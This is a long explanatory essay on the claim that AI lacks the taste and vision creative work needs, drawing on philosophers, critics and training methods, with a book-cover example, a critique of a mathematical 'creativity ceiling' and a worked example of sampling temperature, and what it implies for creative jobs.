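# Whether AI lacks the taste and vision that creative work needs, and what follows for jobs

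## What do people mean when they say AI lacks taste and vision?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code from a written request. As it has improved, many people in creative trades and the technology industry have come to argue that it can make almost anything but cannot tell what is worth making. They say this judgment takes taste or vision, which people have and machines lack, and conclude that work that depends on these qualities will be left for humans. Sari Azout, who runs Sublime, a site similar to Pinterest, called AI "powerful but taste-blind" in a passage quoted in It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era*. Most of the important words in this argument have more than one meaning, and people on both sides shift between those meanings.

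### Creativity, taste, vision and judgement

Suppose a small publisher commissions a cover for a first novel about two sisters who inherit a failing hotel. The designer sends four drafts.

The standard definition of creativity in psychology is producing something both new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives the usual reason for requiring value, which is that a meaningless string of letters can be new without being creative. A book cover would fail this definition if it copied last year's bestseller, or if it was original but shoppers couldn't read the title. Some philosophers add further conditions. Berys Gaut argues that an agent must have made the thing, since a snowflake can be new and beautiful without being creative, and Dustin Stokes argues that the maker must have intended it. Anyone who accepts Stokes's condition and thinks software has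 no intentions can conclude that AI isn't creative without assessing its work.

Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse where no rule settles the matter. The publisher can check by rule that the file fits the printer's template and carries the author's name. No rule picks the best of the four drafts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) writes this division as a sum:

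P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

Here P is people's preference for a piece of work X. V is the part of that preference that an automatic measure can capture, A is the part that people can write down as criteria, T is the part they agree on without being able to say why, and ε is noise and personal liking. Taste includes T and much of A, because an art director can give reasons for a choice even when those reasons don't add up to a rule. The paper covers seven fields, from mathematics to humour, and finds T in some where few people would expect it. Its estimates of the unexplained part range from 8 to 26 per cent across tasks in mathematics and from 8 to 28 per cent in software engineering. Taste therefore extends beyond the arts, for example to a programmer's preference for one working solution over another.

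The blogger henryaj, in *AI has taste now, too*, splits taste in two. Craft taste concerns form once the aim is fixed, such as the rhythm of a sentence, clean code, the spacing of a book's title, or whether the lettering on its cover is readable at thumbnail size. Editorial taste concerns content, meaning what to keep, cut or emphasise for a given audience, such as whether the cover of a quiet family novel should show the sisters in the story or the empty dining room. A cover made with good craft taste but poor editorial taste can still draw in thriller readers who will hate the novel.

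Vision is an idea of what a work or venture should be, held before there is evidence that it will succeed. Our publisher shows it by deciding, before selling a copy, that every novel on the list should look like old hotel stationery. Vision also leads someone to ask for a fifth draft that nobody has drawn, when taste alone would lead them to pick the best of the existing four.

In economics, judgement has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It means deciding what an outcome is worth, as opposed to predicting which outcome will occur. Suppose the sales manager forecasts that the second draft will sell 500 more copies than the others and that the author will loathe it. Both are predictions. However accurate they are, someone still has to judge whether the extra sales are worth an unhappy author.

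Researchers who test AI for taste define it in different ways. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) defines it as telling good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fit to the brief, which is close to craft taste with a little editorial taste added. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) defines it as picking the direction whose advantage will appear only in later work, which is much closer to vision. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so whether it is right to say that "AI has taste" would depend on the definition used.

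### How developers make a language model

The claim also rests on a view of how AI works. Developers build a language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that because prediction is the only goal at this stage, the resulting base model reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including errors and abuse. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. These examples pair instructions with good answers, and the model learns from them to respond to requests.

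In the next stage, preference training, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Another method needs less computation because it skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on these later stages, says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and "preference tuning gives it taste."

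"Taste" in that sentence means agreement with what raters choose, and much of the dispute is about whether that counts as taste. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby thinks the models already contain something like taste. In an interview with Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, he pointed out that they absorb judgements of taste from the literary criticism in their training text and from the scores that raters give their answers. henryaj accepts that the models were trained on criticism but thinks preference training suppresses what they learned from it by pushing them towards whatever the median user finds inoffensive.

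The last stage uses verifiable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check, such as whether code passes a test or the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. The model makes many attempts, and the developers strengthen whatever led to the ones that pass. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began this shift in September 2024 with its o1 model, and nearly every other major laboratory followed. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, credits the paper on R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, with presenting the method as a new, or at least modified, way to build reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. *What Broke & Why* adds that this kind of training can reinforce only attempts that the model already makes. The handbook says this stage also supplies "judgment", by which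 it means knowing when to search again, which path to commit to and when to stop.

### Two meanings of "reasoning"

People who say that AI "only reasons over patterns in past work" may mean either of two things. One is statistical prediction, in which a model extracts regularities from existing text and continues them. Critics who stress this call such models "stochastic parrots". The artist Ahmad Moussa uses the phrase this way and, in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds* (2026), contrasts such prediction with a practice that relies on hunches and the wish to see what could be.

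The other is the step-by-step work of reasoning models. In a year-end review that Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that models trained with verifiable rewards learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they solve it. He put "reasoning" in quotation marks and said only that the strategies look like reasoning to humans.

Statistical prediction and step-by-step reasoning give rise to different complaints. The complaint about prediction applies to every language model and raises the question of whether anything original can come out of old material. The complaint about reasoning is narrower, that the training behind it rewards tasks with checkable answers, which a novel doesn't have. Someone who starts with "reasoning models write dull prose" and concludes that "AI can only recombine" has switched from the second complaint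 to the first.

### Where the claim came from

People have offered taste as an answer to automation before. Nguyen traces the idea to 1835, when the British politician William Ewart argued in Parliament that French luxury goods outsold British ones because the French had better taste. A committee followed, then publicly funded design schools and the museum that is now the V&A. The Victorians disagreed about how to teach taste but assumed it could be taught. In the technology industry, the reference point is Steve Jobs, who said in a 1996 documentary that Microsoft had "absolutely no taste". Moussa recounts that Jobs meant the company lacked original ideas and brought little culture into its products, which is a complaint more about vision than about polish.

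The example people now repeat most comes from the record producer Rick Rubin. In January 2023 he told Anderson Cooper of the American programme *60 Minutes* that he barely played an instrument and could not work a soundboard (Rev, *Rick Rubin The 60 Minutes Interview Transcript*). Cooper asked what artists were paying him for. Rubin answered that it was "the confidence that I have in my taste" and his ability to express what he felt (CBS News, *Rick Rubin's stripped down approach to making music*). They were discussing record production, not AI. Nguyen's account of the much-shared clip ends at the word "taste", which leaves out the second skill Rubin named. Someone could have excellent taste without being able to put a reaction into words that a musician can use.

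The fullest early statement about AI is Luke Drago's *The Future of Taste* (2025). Drago co-founded the company Workshop Labs and co-wrote an essay series on what happens to people once AI becomes the dominant factor of production (Future of Life Institute, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, 2025). *The Future of Taste* uses "taste" for what is here called vision, plus the judgement and conviction to act on it. A person with taste in this sense can choose a new direction "without obvious prior evidence of success". Drago argues that AI might improve much faster at carrying out tasks than at choosing a direction, because code has correct answers, while "what should my next album sound like" has none, and a founder learns only years later whether the company was a good idea. If so, people could compete for longer in work that sets direction, and the best of them perhaps even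 after AI had become competitive.

Drago offered a little evidence from his own experience. The Claude model of late 2024 criticized his drafts well but wrote poor ones itself, so he wrote first and asked it for comments afterwards. He also found GPT-4.5 a better writer than o1 pro, a reasoning model. Developers have long since replaced all of these models. Drago called his essay an uncertain examination, and allowed in its closing line that the next model might have better taste than everyone.

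The claim reached a wide public in February 2026. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that taste would matter even more in the AI age, because once everyone can make things, "the big differentiator is what you choose to make". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "taste is a new core skill". In these remarks, neither man mentioned job security or said that AI has no taste. Reports such as *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) made the link to jobs, presenting taste as something that could get a person hired and keep their job secure. In the same week, the payments company Block announced that it was laying off 4,000 of its more than 10,000 staff, partly because of AI.

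A New York Times report from spring 2026, republished in Malaysia's The Star as *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?*, found the idea well established among programmers who worried about their own usefulness. Among designers, It's Nice That's *No shortcuts* stated in August that judgement now matters more than execution. Yet by then AI companies were advertising taste as a feature. In April, Anthropic, which makes Claude, called its Opus 4.7 model "more tasteful", and a spokesperson told Axios (*AI's taste test*, 2026) that this meant output closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work. Weatherby suspects that the industry describes taste as the last thing left to humans out of anxiety, because managers have to explain what they are for if software writes the code.

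### The argument in steps

Few of these people set out the whole argument, but put together it runs as follows.

1. Creative work needs taste and vision.
2. AI has only reasoning over patterns in past work.
3. So AI cannot do creative work.
4. So the jobs that contain creative work are safe.

The third step follows from the first two only if no amount of reasoning over patterns can produce taste or vision, which is an unstated premise. The argument also depends on the AI working alone. If a model generates forty covers and a person picks the best one, the person supplies the taste, but the model still does the drawing. Making work and choosing it are separate abilities, and a firm may need to hire people for only one of them.

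The inference from the third step to the fourth is weaker, and the fourth would not follow even if the first three were true. If a designer charges £600 for a cover and a model produces one for £5, the publisher may agree that the designer's is better but doubt that it is worth the extra £595.

Jobs can be lost even where the work still needs human taste. henryaj imagines a creative director who, with Claude, can do the work of a director and three juniors. The work that needs taste survives, but three of the four people lose their jobs. If only a fraction *s* of the hours in a trade need taste, and AI takes over the rest without taking up any of the workers' time, each person can finish 1/*s* times as many projects. Employment then holds steady only if clients order 1/*s* times as much. If *s* is a quarter, clients would have to commission four times as many covers. They might, since cheaper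 things often sell in greater quantity, but that is an assumption about demand and doesn't follow from anything about taste.

How much taste protects workers also depends on how many people have it. If it is common, many people will compete to sell it and pay may fall, but if it is rare, it will protect only a few. Drago noted that there are far fewer Shakespeares than email writers, and asked what role would remain for people without taste and whether anyone could teach it to them. In the Times report, Jamey Gannon, a brand designer who runs a course on using AI like a creative director, doubts that she could teach someone to have taste. But she thinks that a year of watching Wes Anderson films, using Pinterest daily and working on their personal style would improve it.

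### Three strengths of the claim

"AI lacks taste" can mean that AI can never have it. Axios found this view among optimists and critics of AI who agree on little else. Su (2026), in *“Taste” Will Not Save You*, suspects that many who hold it mean by taste some ineffable quality unique to humans, in which case nothing a machine did could count as evidence against them. A more specific claim would say what AI is missing. The Times report mentions one candidate, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory that taste comes from a person's *habitus*, the way social position shapes how someone perceives and reacts to the world. A model has no upbringing or social class. At least one firm, Patron Fund, has treated this as an engineering problem. It told Axios that it was building agents that would acquire taste through accumulated experience, including "Daisy", which follows fashion week and K-pop.

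A more modest claim is that AI currently lacks taste. This is Drago's position, and roughly that of the investor Marc Andreessen, who by Axios's account thinks AI cannot yet tell which companies are the best to back. The claim can be tested only if it specifies a task and a date. Su complains that many people redefine taste whenever a model catches up, first as writing good code, then as designing good interfaces, then as knowing which apps people want. In February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex already showed something like taste. He saw no reason for taste to remain unique to humans, because "if an AI can train on it, it can learn it."

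Another version of the claim is that people will still want a human to choose, even if AI has taste. A publisher might want an art director who can answer to the author for the cover, even if a model would have picked the same one. Emily Segal, a co-founder of the brand consultancy Nemesis, told the Times that good taste depends on personal idiosyncrasy and is always relative, so a copy of it is bad taste by definition. If clients agree, they will pay for a particular person's choice however well a model imitates it. This version depends on what buyers will pay for, so tests of AI's ability cannot settle it. It is easy to confuse with the others because some people define taste as something only a human can exercise. For the developer Shawn Wang and others in the Times report, taste is the judgement of a person who guides the machine and selects from its output. The investor and writer Will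 Manidis thinks this is a poor role to defend. He calls it a "fundamental demotion" that leaves people at the end of the chain of creation, evaluating what has already been produced.

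## Does creativity depend on taste and vision?

The first step of the argument is that creative work needs taste and vision, but these could be the maker's or someone else's. A good editor can make up for a novelist's poor judgement, and a painter whom nobody understood can find admirers fifty years later. If it is enough for someone else to have taste, a machine without any might still make creative work. The argument therefore works only if the taste and vision must belong to the maker.

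### Who decides which work is better

*Of the Standard of Taste*, a 1757 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, begins with two common beliefs that conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person perceiving it, so nobody's feeling about a poem can be wrong. The other is that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

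Hume answered that some people judge art better than others. He borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume called this sensitivity delicacy. A good critic also has practice in the art, has compared many works, judges without prejudice and has the good sense to see how the parts serve the purpose of the whole. Hume's standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of such critics.

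An old objection is that this is circular, since people recognise good critics by whether they like good books, and good books by whether good critics like them. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. The key in the cask confirmed the tasters' sensitivity without anyone having to agree about the wine. He also allowed that good critics will differ without any of them being at fault. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard could settle which preference was right.

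Hume's standard does not refer to how a work came about. He said a poet needs judgement and taste to write well, but critics applying his standard need not ask whether the poet had either. He also wanted them to put aside any friendship with the author. A chemical sensor could have detected the iron in that cask but could not have determined whether it spoiled the wine, because on Hume's view that depends on how people with good palates feel when they drink it. A machine with no feelings of its own could still meet the standard by accurately predicting theirs.

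Bourdieu, who traced taste to social position, doubted that there is much for refined critics to detect. As Nguyen summarises *Distinction*, Bourdieu's study of French tastes, cultivating taste is largely a matter of becoming fluent in the codes of the elite. Hume's essay gives this view some support. It says that crude painting would delight "a peasant or Indian", and it ranks John Bunyan, a tinker, too far below Joseph Addison, an essayist who became secretary of state, for the two to be compared. *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since outlasted Addison's essays among almost all readers except specialists. Hume expected time to correct prejudices and could say that it has corrected this one, but the prejudice was his own, and he had mistaken it for an obvious truth.

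Nguyen finds Bourdieu too cynical. She orders cardamom pastries, for example, because a former girlfriend grew up speaking Swedish at home, which is a social influence but hardly a strategy for social advancement. She prefers Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, in which people who judge something beautiful compare their own reaction with how they imagine others would react, then try to persuade others to agree without being able to prove the judgment.

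On either account, taste doesn't seem especially hard for a machine to imitate. If Bourdieu is right, taste is a code that people pick up through exposure, and it appears throughout the text and images that developers train models on. A model could learn this code, even though it could not acquire the social position that the code signals. On Arendt's account, a model trained on people's preferences learns to anticipate their reactions, which is half of what she describes. The model may have no reaction of its own to compare with theirs, but buyers may not care whether it does.

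### Making and correcting

Hume said little about where good work comes from. Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), attributed it to both genius and taste. He defined genius as an inborn talent for producing things that no rule could have specified. He thought anyone clever enough could learn every step that Newton took, but Homer could not have taught another person to write like him, because he didn't know how his ideas had come to him. Kant required a work of genius to be original and also to serve as a model for others, since there can be "original nonsense". These two requirements are close to the standard definition of creativity in psychology.

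Kant held that taste judges and corrects but produces nothing. Genius supplies the material, and the artist then shapes it through many attempts, which he called a slow and even painful process. Taste restrains genius and "severely clips its wings", and where the two conflict, he would sooner sacrifice some genius. He also thought that either could occur without the other, so a poem may be pretty, elegant and faultless in taste but still "soulless". People who find chatbot prose smooth and lifeless make much the same complaint. In Kant's terms, a model that writes such prose has taste but lacks genius, which is nearly the opposite of the slogan that AI can make anything but has no taste.

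Kant was inconsistent about how taste relates to genius. *A New Look at Kant's Genius* points out that he treated taste in one place as part of genius and in another as something external that disciplines it. If taste can be external, another person can supply it, so an inventive artist with a good editor meets Kant's requirements for the work, and an inventive machine with a good editor might too.

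In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a theory that makes a similar division but doesn't rely on genius. A person generates variations on an idea without knowing which will work, and keeps the ones that do. Psychologists call this blind variation and selective retention. Much of the controversy over the theory comes from the word "blind", because it sounds like "random". In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton tried to clear this up by describing each idea with three quantities: how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. A variation can therefore be blind without being random, if the person has to try it to find out how useful it is. Simonton found the controversy still unresolved more than fifty years after Campbell's article.

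In Campbell's scheme, people use taste to select among variations. A creative process could hardly do without it. A monkey at a typewriter might in principle produce a good play, but somebody would have to read through the rest of its output to find it. The better the variations, the less taste it takes to select among them. Suppose an art director accepts 90 per cent of good cover designs and, by mistake, 10 per cent of bad ones. If one design in a hundred is good, she will accept 9 good covers and 99 bad ones from a thousand designs. If one in four is good, she will accept 225 good covers and 75 bad ones. Her taste is the same in both cases, but the share of good covers among those she accepts rises from one in twelve to three in four.

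Some of the judgment can therefore happen while someone is coming up with ideas, rather than when they choose among them. An experienced designer seldom thinks of the hopeless covers in the first place. Preference training has a comparable effect on a model, because raters' past choices change what it produces next.

Campbell's critics doubt that making and selecting can be separated so neatly. Gabora (2013), discussing Picasso's *Guernica*, argued that each sketch changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next one, so a series of sketches is nothing like a generation of animals competing to survive. A designer working on the novel about the failing hotel may draw the empty dining room, only then realize that the book is about absence, and throw out the picture of the sisters that she liked an hour earlier. On this view, an artist's taste for a particular work comes partly from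 making it.

That strengthens Manidis's complaint in "Against Taste" that selecting demotes people to the end of the chain of creation. *Taste is a new core skill* (didoriot, 2026) quotes a passage in which he instead places people at the beginning, taking part in the making. This may be a fair complaint about dignity, but it doesn't show that creative work can do without taste. If Gabora is right, selecting also has a practical drawback, because someone who picks from forty finished covers never gets the chance to change her mind by drawing one.

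In *The system can generate options. It cannot supply ownership*, Belshaw relays a possible answer from Raj Nandan Sharma, who contrasts "passive selection" with active shaping. An art director who sends back a draft, moves the window and asks to see the same room at dusk is using a machine to draw, but she does more than choose among finished images. Her work is closer to the slow correction Kant describes.

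### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

Kant thought genius was rare and confined it to the arts. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, treats creativity as an ordinary part of intelligence that everyone has to some degree. She adds surprise to the usual requirements of novelty and value, and separates ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve has been creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden distinguishes three ways people come up with such ideas, and taste plays a different role in each.

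Shakespeare's line is an example of combination, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. It works because sleep mends a worried mind much as knitting mends a sleeve. A computer can pair ideas endlessly, but nearly all the pairs will be pointless, so choosing among them takes taste. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) argued that combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for AI, because recognising an apt comparison takes a lifetime's general knowledge, which no program then had. That reason has weakened now that developers train models on a large part of what people have written.

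Exploration means finding new things within an existing style, whose rules are mostly unspoken. Portrait artists in Leicester Square do it every day. AARON, a drawing program that the artist Harold Cohen developed from the late 1960s, did it too, and galleries including the Tate have shown its pictures. AARON didn't need to judge its drawings afterwards, because Cohen had built his understanding of drawing into its rules. The results still went beyond his own taste. He called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and admitted that it used colour schemes he wouldn't have had the courage to try.

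Boden's third kind, transformation, changes or drops one of the rules that define a style. Chemists once took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that in benzene the string closes into a ring, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry. Boden also describes programs that randomly change the rules they use to generate pictures. A person supplies all the taste by picking the most attractive results, which the program uses to breed the next batch. She thought making such changes was relatively easy and the hard part was stating people's aesthetic values clearly enough.

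Transformative work is also hard to judge by taste, because people learned their standards from work made under the old rules. Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. A publisher who judged only by existing taste would reject a lot of work that later readers admire. Vision seems to matter here because someone has to persist while the available evidence is against them. Boden's examples also suggest that transformation is rare. She thought that even the greatest artists and scientists mostly explore, and that Mozart spent most of his time in spaces that his few moments of transformation had opened.

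### Schoenberg's vision

*A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) makes the best-known philosophical case that creativity needs a person. Sean Dorrance Kelly bases the case on a change of standards, with the composer Arnold Schoenberg as his central example. A concert Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in March 1913 ended in a riot, but he became one of the most influential composers of the century. He arranged the twelve notes by rules that let none of them dominate, and his techniques have since spread to film scores and the solos of Miles Davis.

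Kelly grants that an algorithm that rewrote its own rules of composition could easily produce music as strange to us as Schoenberg's was to Vienna. But strange music counts as creative only if some community comes to accept it as good, and people can't use the existing standard to approve a work that breaks with it. Kelly thinks listeners accepted Schoenberg because they could hear in his music a vision of the world as it should be, spare, clean and modern. Schoenberg needn't have been conscious of this vision, but listeners had to be able to interpret the music as expressing it. Kelly argues that interpreting a machine's music this way would be a mistake, like crediting a monkey with writing *Othello* because it had hit the right keys, since an algorithm is not a moral agent and has no view of what is good for people.

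Kelly acknowledges that his argument covers only work that overturns a tradition. He accepts that a machine might write music in the style of Bach that some experts would prefer to Bach's own. He also allows that a machine might count as a creative mathematician if it solved a great open problem in mathematics, which was hypothetical in 2019. Most people who earn a living from music have more in common with Straus than with Schoenberg, so even if Kelly is right about radical innovation, very few jobs consist of it.

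Kelly's argument also assumes that having a human mind takes more than a brain that runs the right algorithms. Many philosophers and AI researchers would reject this assumption, and anyone who does will see no reason why a machine could not have a vision of the good.

One of Kelly's own examples raises a further difficulty, because it suggests that a new idea and the vision to see its significance can come from different sources. He notes that Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and others had written down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, who gets the credit because he understood what they meant and could convey it. Similarly, if a composer found a twelve-note method among a machine's outputs, saw what it was good for and persuaded an audience, music would change just as much, even though the method came from a machine.

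The composer may not be necessary either. Listeners who didn't know where a piece came from might hear a vision in it, and other musicians might start to copy it. Kelly could reply that they had made a mistake, but by then their standards would have changed. He admits that people may one day attribute creativity to machines, but thinks they would be belittling themselves if they did. That is a judgement about what people ought to say, and it doesn't limit what a machine could cause them to like.

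### Choices at every scale

Kelly's argument allows that machines could do everyday creative work. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, tries to rule that out too. He describes art as the result of many choices. By his rough count, a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, and a 100-word prompt about 100. The program has to make the other 9,900. It can average the choices of other writers, which makes the story bland, or imitate a particular writer, which makes it derivative.

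Chiang spends much of the essay attacking the idea that vision is enough without execution. He thinks the countless small choices matter as much as the few large ones, and that artistry lies in the relation between them. He doubts that a thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same. He says many novelists have met a stranger who offers to share a great idea for a book in exchange for half the proceeds. Counting choices is also a problem for the view that taste is enough. Picking one cover from forty is equivalent to making only five or six yes-or-no choices, since each one halves the pile.

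An obvious objection is that photography also once seemed to involve few choices. Chiang replies that photographers turned out to have a vast number of choices, whereas a text prompt has room for few. But he also describes how the film director Bennett Miller got around this limit. Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, repeatedly rewriting his prompts and telling the program to revise the results, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang accepts that someone with such fine control over the images could be called an artist. He doubts that companies want to serve users like Miller, because they sell their products on the promise that people get out far more than they put in. This is a forecast about the market, and a company could prove it wrong by selling a better tool.

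The claim that art takes ten thousand choices is also ambiguous. It may mean that ten thousand details have to be chosen well, or that a person has to choose them. A model does select every word of a story. Chiang discounts its choices partly because he finds the results bland, a claim readers can check against the work. His other reason is that the model means nothing by them. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone, so in his view it isn't using language. In a later talk, Chiang called art a concentrated form of intention and generative AI a dilution of it.

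He compares a model's sentences to the spots on a butterfly's wings that look like a predator's eyes. The comparison is good, but it partly weakens his argument. The spots make birds less likely to eat the butterfly even though there is no predator behind them. Likewise, a thriller could keep a reader up until three in the morning even if nobody meant anything by it.

Two critics replied within a week. Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, argued that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was not writing good poetry at the time but denied that the technology made it impossible. He found it mysterious that models so capable at other things were making such poor progress in the arts. If Oliver is right to be puzzled, the bad poems of 2024 had a more specific cause than a lack of intention, and later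 models might not have the same fault.

### The work and its maker

The word "creative" can describe a work that is new and valuable, or it can credit the maker for producing the work in the right way. Gaut's requirement of an agent and Stokes's requirement of intention both concern the maker. Kant noticed that people also use the word "art" partly to describe where a thing came from. Someone who finds a piece of shaped wood in a bog calls it a product of art because whoever cut it had a purpose in mind. A honeycomb's cells are just as regular, but Kant thought that people call them art only by analogy, since bees don't reason about what they build.

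Most of the familiar objections to creative computers grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the machine's work is as good as a person's. Boden points this out about several of them: that the creativity is really the programmer's, that a machine has no consciousness, desires or values and so can't appreciate what it is doing, and that art is communication between human beings. In *Computer models of creativity*, Boden (2000) agreed with readers who thought that computers can't really be creative. By 2009 she thought the question had no clear answer. Both times she set it aside and discussed what programs could make and what they could teach psychologists.

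Strict conditions on the maker may exclude people as well as AI. Kant's genius doesn't know where the ideas come from and can't produce them at will, so a poet can hardly have intended each one. Someone defending the intention condition can reply that intending to write a poem is enough, and that a model has no such purpose except the one its user gave it. That is reasonable, but the user does have a purpose, and in a case like Miller's the credit can go to the user. It is also unclear whether a maker needs curiosity. Boden compares exploring a style to turning off a motorway and wondering what is round the corner. Such curiosity may explain why a person keeps exploring, but AARON produced thousands of drawings without it.

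A publisher commissioning a cover needs drafts that include something fresh, a person or process that can recognise it, and readers who will respond. Whether she can buy the cover from a machine depends on those needs. Whether the maker was curious or deserves to be called creative matters only if that is part of what she is paying for, as it sometimes would be. Chiang discusses an advertisement that Google withdrew in 2024, in which a father uses its chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. He observes that a letter the girl wrote herself would probably have looked like countless others, but would have mattered to the athlete because the girl meant it.

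## Does learning from past work rule out originality?

The next step of the argument is that AI has only the patterns in past work to go on, so a system that learns to predict what people have already written should produce what people already expect. The critic William Deresiewicz makes this case in *Why AI Will Never Rival Human Creativity*, published in Persuasion. He defines originality as a low-probability choice, and writes that language models make high-probability choices while artists do the opposite. His examples of artists' choices include the African masks in Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, the footnotes in David Foster Wallace's *Infinite Jest*, and the critic Elizabeth Hardwick's phrase about the "clamorous serenity" of Robert Frost's old age.

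Deresiewicz concedes that someone might program a computer to make unlikely choices. But he thinks it couldn't tell whether the results were any good, because people judge art against their experience of the world and a machine has none. This claim about taste could be true even if the claim about probability were false. He still thinks artists' livelihoods are at risk. He expects AI art to displace human art, since people have long accepted cheap goods in place of better ones.

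### A ceiling of 0.25

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, turned a similar thought into mathematics in 2025. As Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains, Cropley took the standard definition of creativity, novelty combined with effectiveness, and applied it to a model's choice of the next word. After "The cat sat on the…", the word "mat" is effective but predictable, while "red wrench" is novel but makes no sense. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a word, the argument treats *p* as the word's effectiveness and 1 − *p* as its novelty, and multiplies them:

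C = p(1 − p)

The arithmetic is correct. The product equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², and since a square is never negative, C can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when *p* is one half. A word with a probability of 0.9 scores only 0.09, and so does a word with a probability of 0.1. Cropley placed 0.25 at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity. In a press release from the University of South Australia (2025), he said that a skilled writer or artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but "an LLM never will". (An LLM is a large language model.)

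The mistake is to assume that a word's probability measures how well it works. Suppose a novelist has to name the failing hotel. A hundred names might do equally well, and a model that had learned this would give each a probability of about 1 per cent. Under the formula, each name would then have an effectiveness of about 0.01, although they all suit the book. Because probabilities must add up to one, each name's probability falls as the number of good names grows, even though the name itself is no worse. Creative tasks tend to have many good answers, so the formula is most misleading for them.

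The formula also applies to people. "Clamorous" is an unlikely word before "serenity", so if low probability means low effectiveness, Hardwick's phrase scores close to zero, far below the supposed limit for AI. If her phrase works despite its low probability, then effectiveness isn't *p*, and the supposed limit doesn't hold for a model that writes the same two words.

Dolan mentions some of these limits, including that novelty and effectiveness needn't be exact opposites. He also reports that Cropley cited tests in which AI stories and solutions ranked around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Such tests are evidence about the models tested, but they can't establish a permanent mathematical limit.

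### How a model picks a word

A model doesn't have to use the likeliest word either. At each step it gives a probability to every token it knows, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes the odds. If a word's original probability is pᵢ, its new probability is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum over all the words makes the new probabilities add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds alone, a lower one favours the likely words, and a higher one evens things out. Suppose that only four words could complete "The dining room was…":

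| Word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 83% | 60% | 43% |
| quiet | 14% | 25% | 28% |
| patient | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Tuesday | 1% | 5% | 12% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always writes "empty". At a temperature of 2, it chooses another word more than half the time. "Patient" is a fairly good choice, because it makes the room sound as if it is waiting for guests. But the higher temperature more than doubles the chance of the nonsensical "Tuesday" and raises the chance of "patient" by a smaller factor. According to Neuroscience News, researchers who turned up the temperature got more varied answers, but the answers soon became gibberish. Improbable choices are therefore easy to produce, and the hard part is picking out the good ones, as Deresiewicz suspected.

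### Improbable words and original works

Improbability is weak evidence that a text is original, because nearly every dull paragraph is also extremely improbable. If every word in a 100-word paragraph had a probability of one half, the chance of getting exactly that paragraph would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

An original book can also consist mostly of predictable words, because the probability of each word depends on what came before it. Suppose the hotel itself narrates the hotel novel. Few novelists would choose that narrator, but after the first page introduces it, "my east wing aches in the damp" is a fairly natural sentence. The writer needs to make one improbable decision and then thousands of choices that fit it. A user could supply that decision in a prompt, or a model could arrive at it by listing possible narrators before it starts to write.

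A good plot needs more than surprise. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, the literary scholar Elkins (2026) argues that events in fiction should be hard to foresee but seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth Bennet into seeing her own prejudice, but Austen has already planted clues, such as Wickham's evasiveness. Raising a language model's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, would produce stranger sentences but wouldn't plant clues like these.

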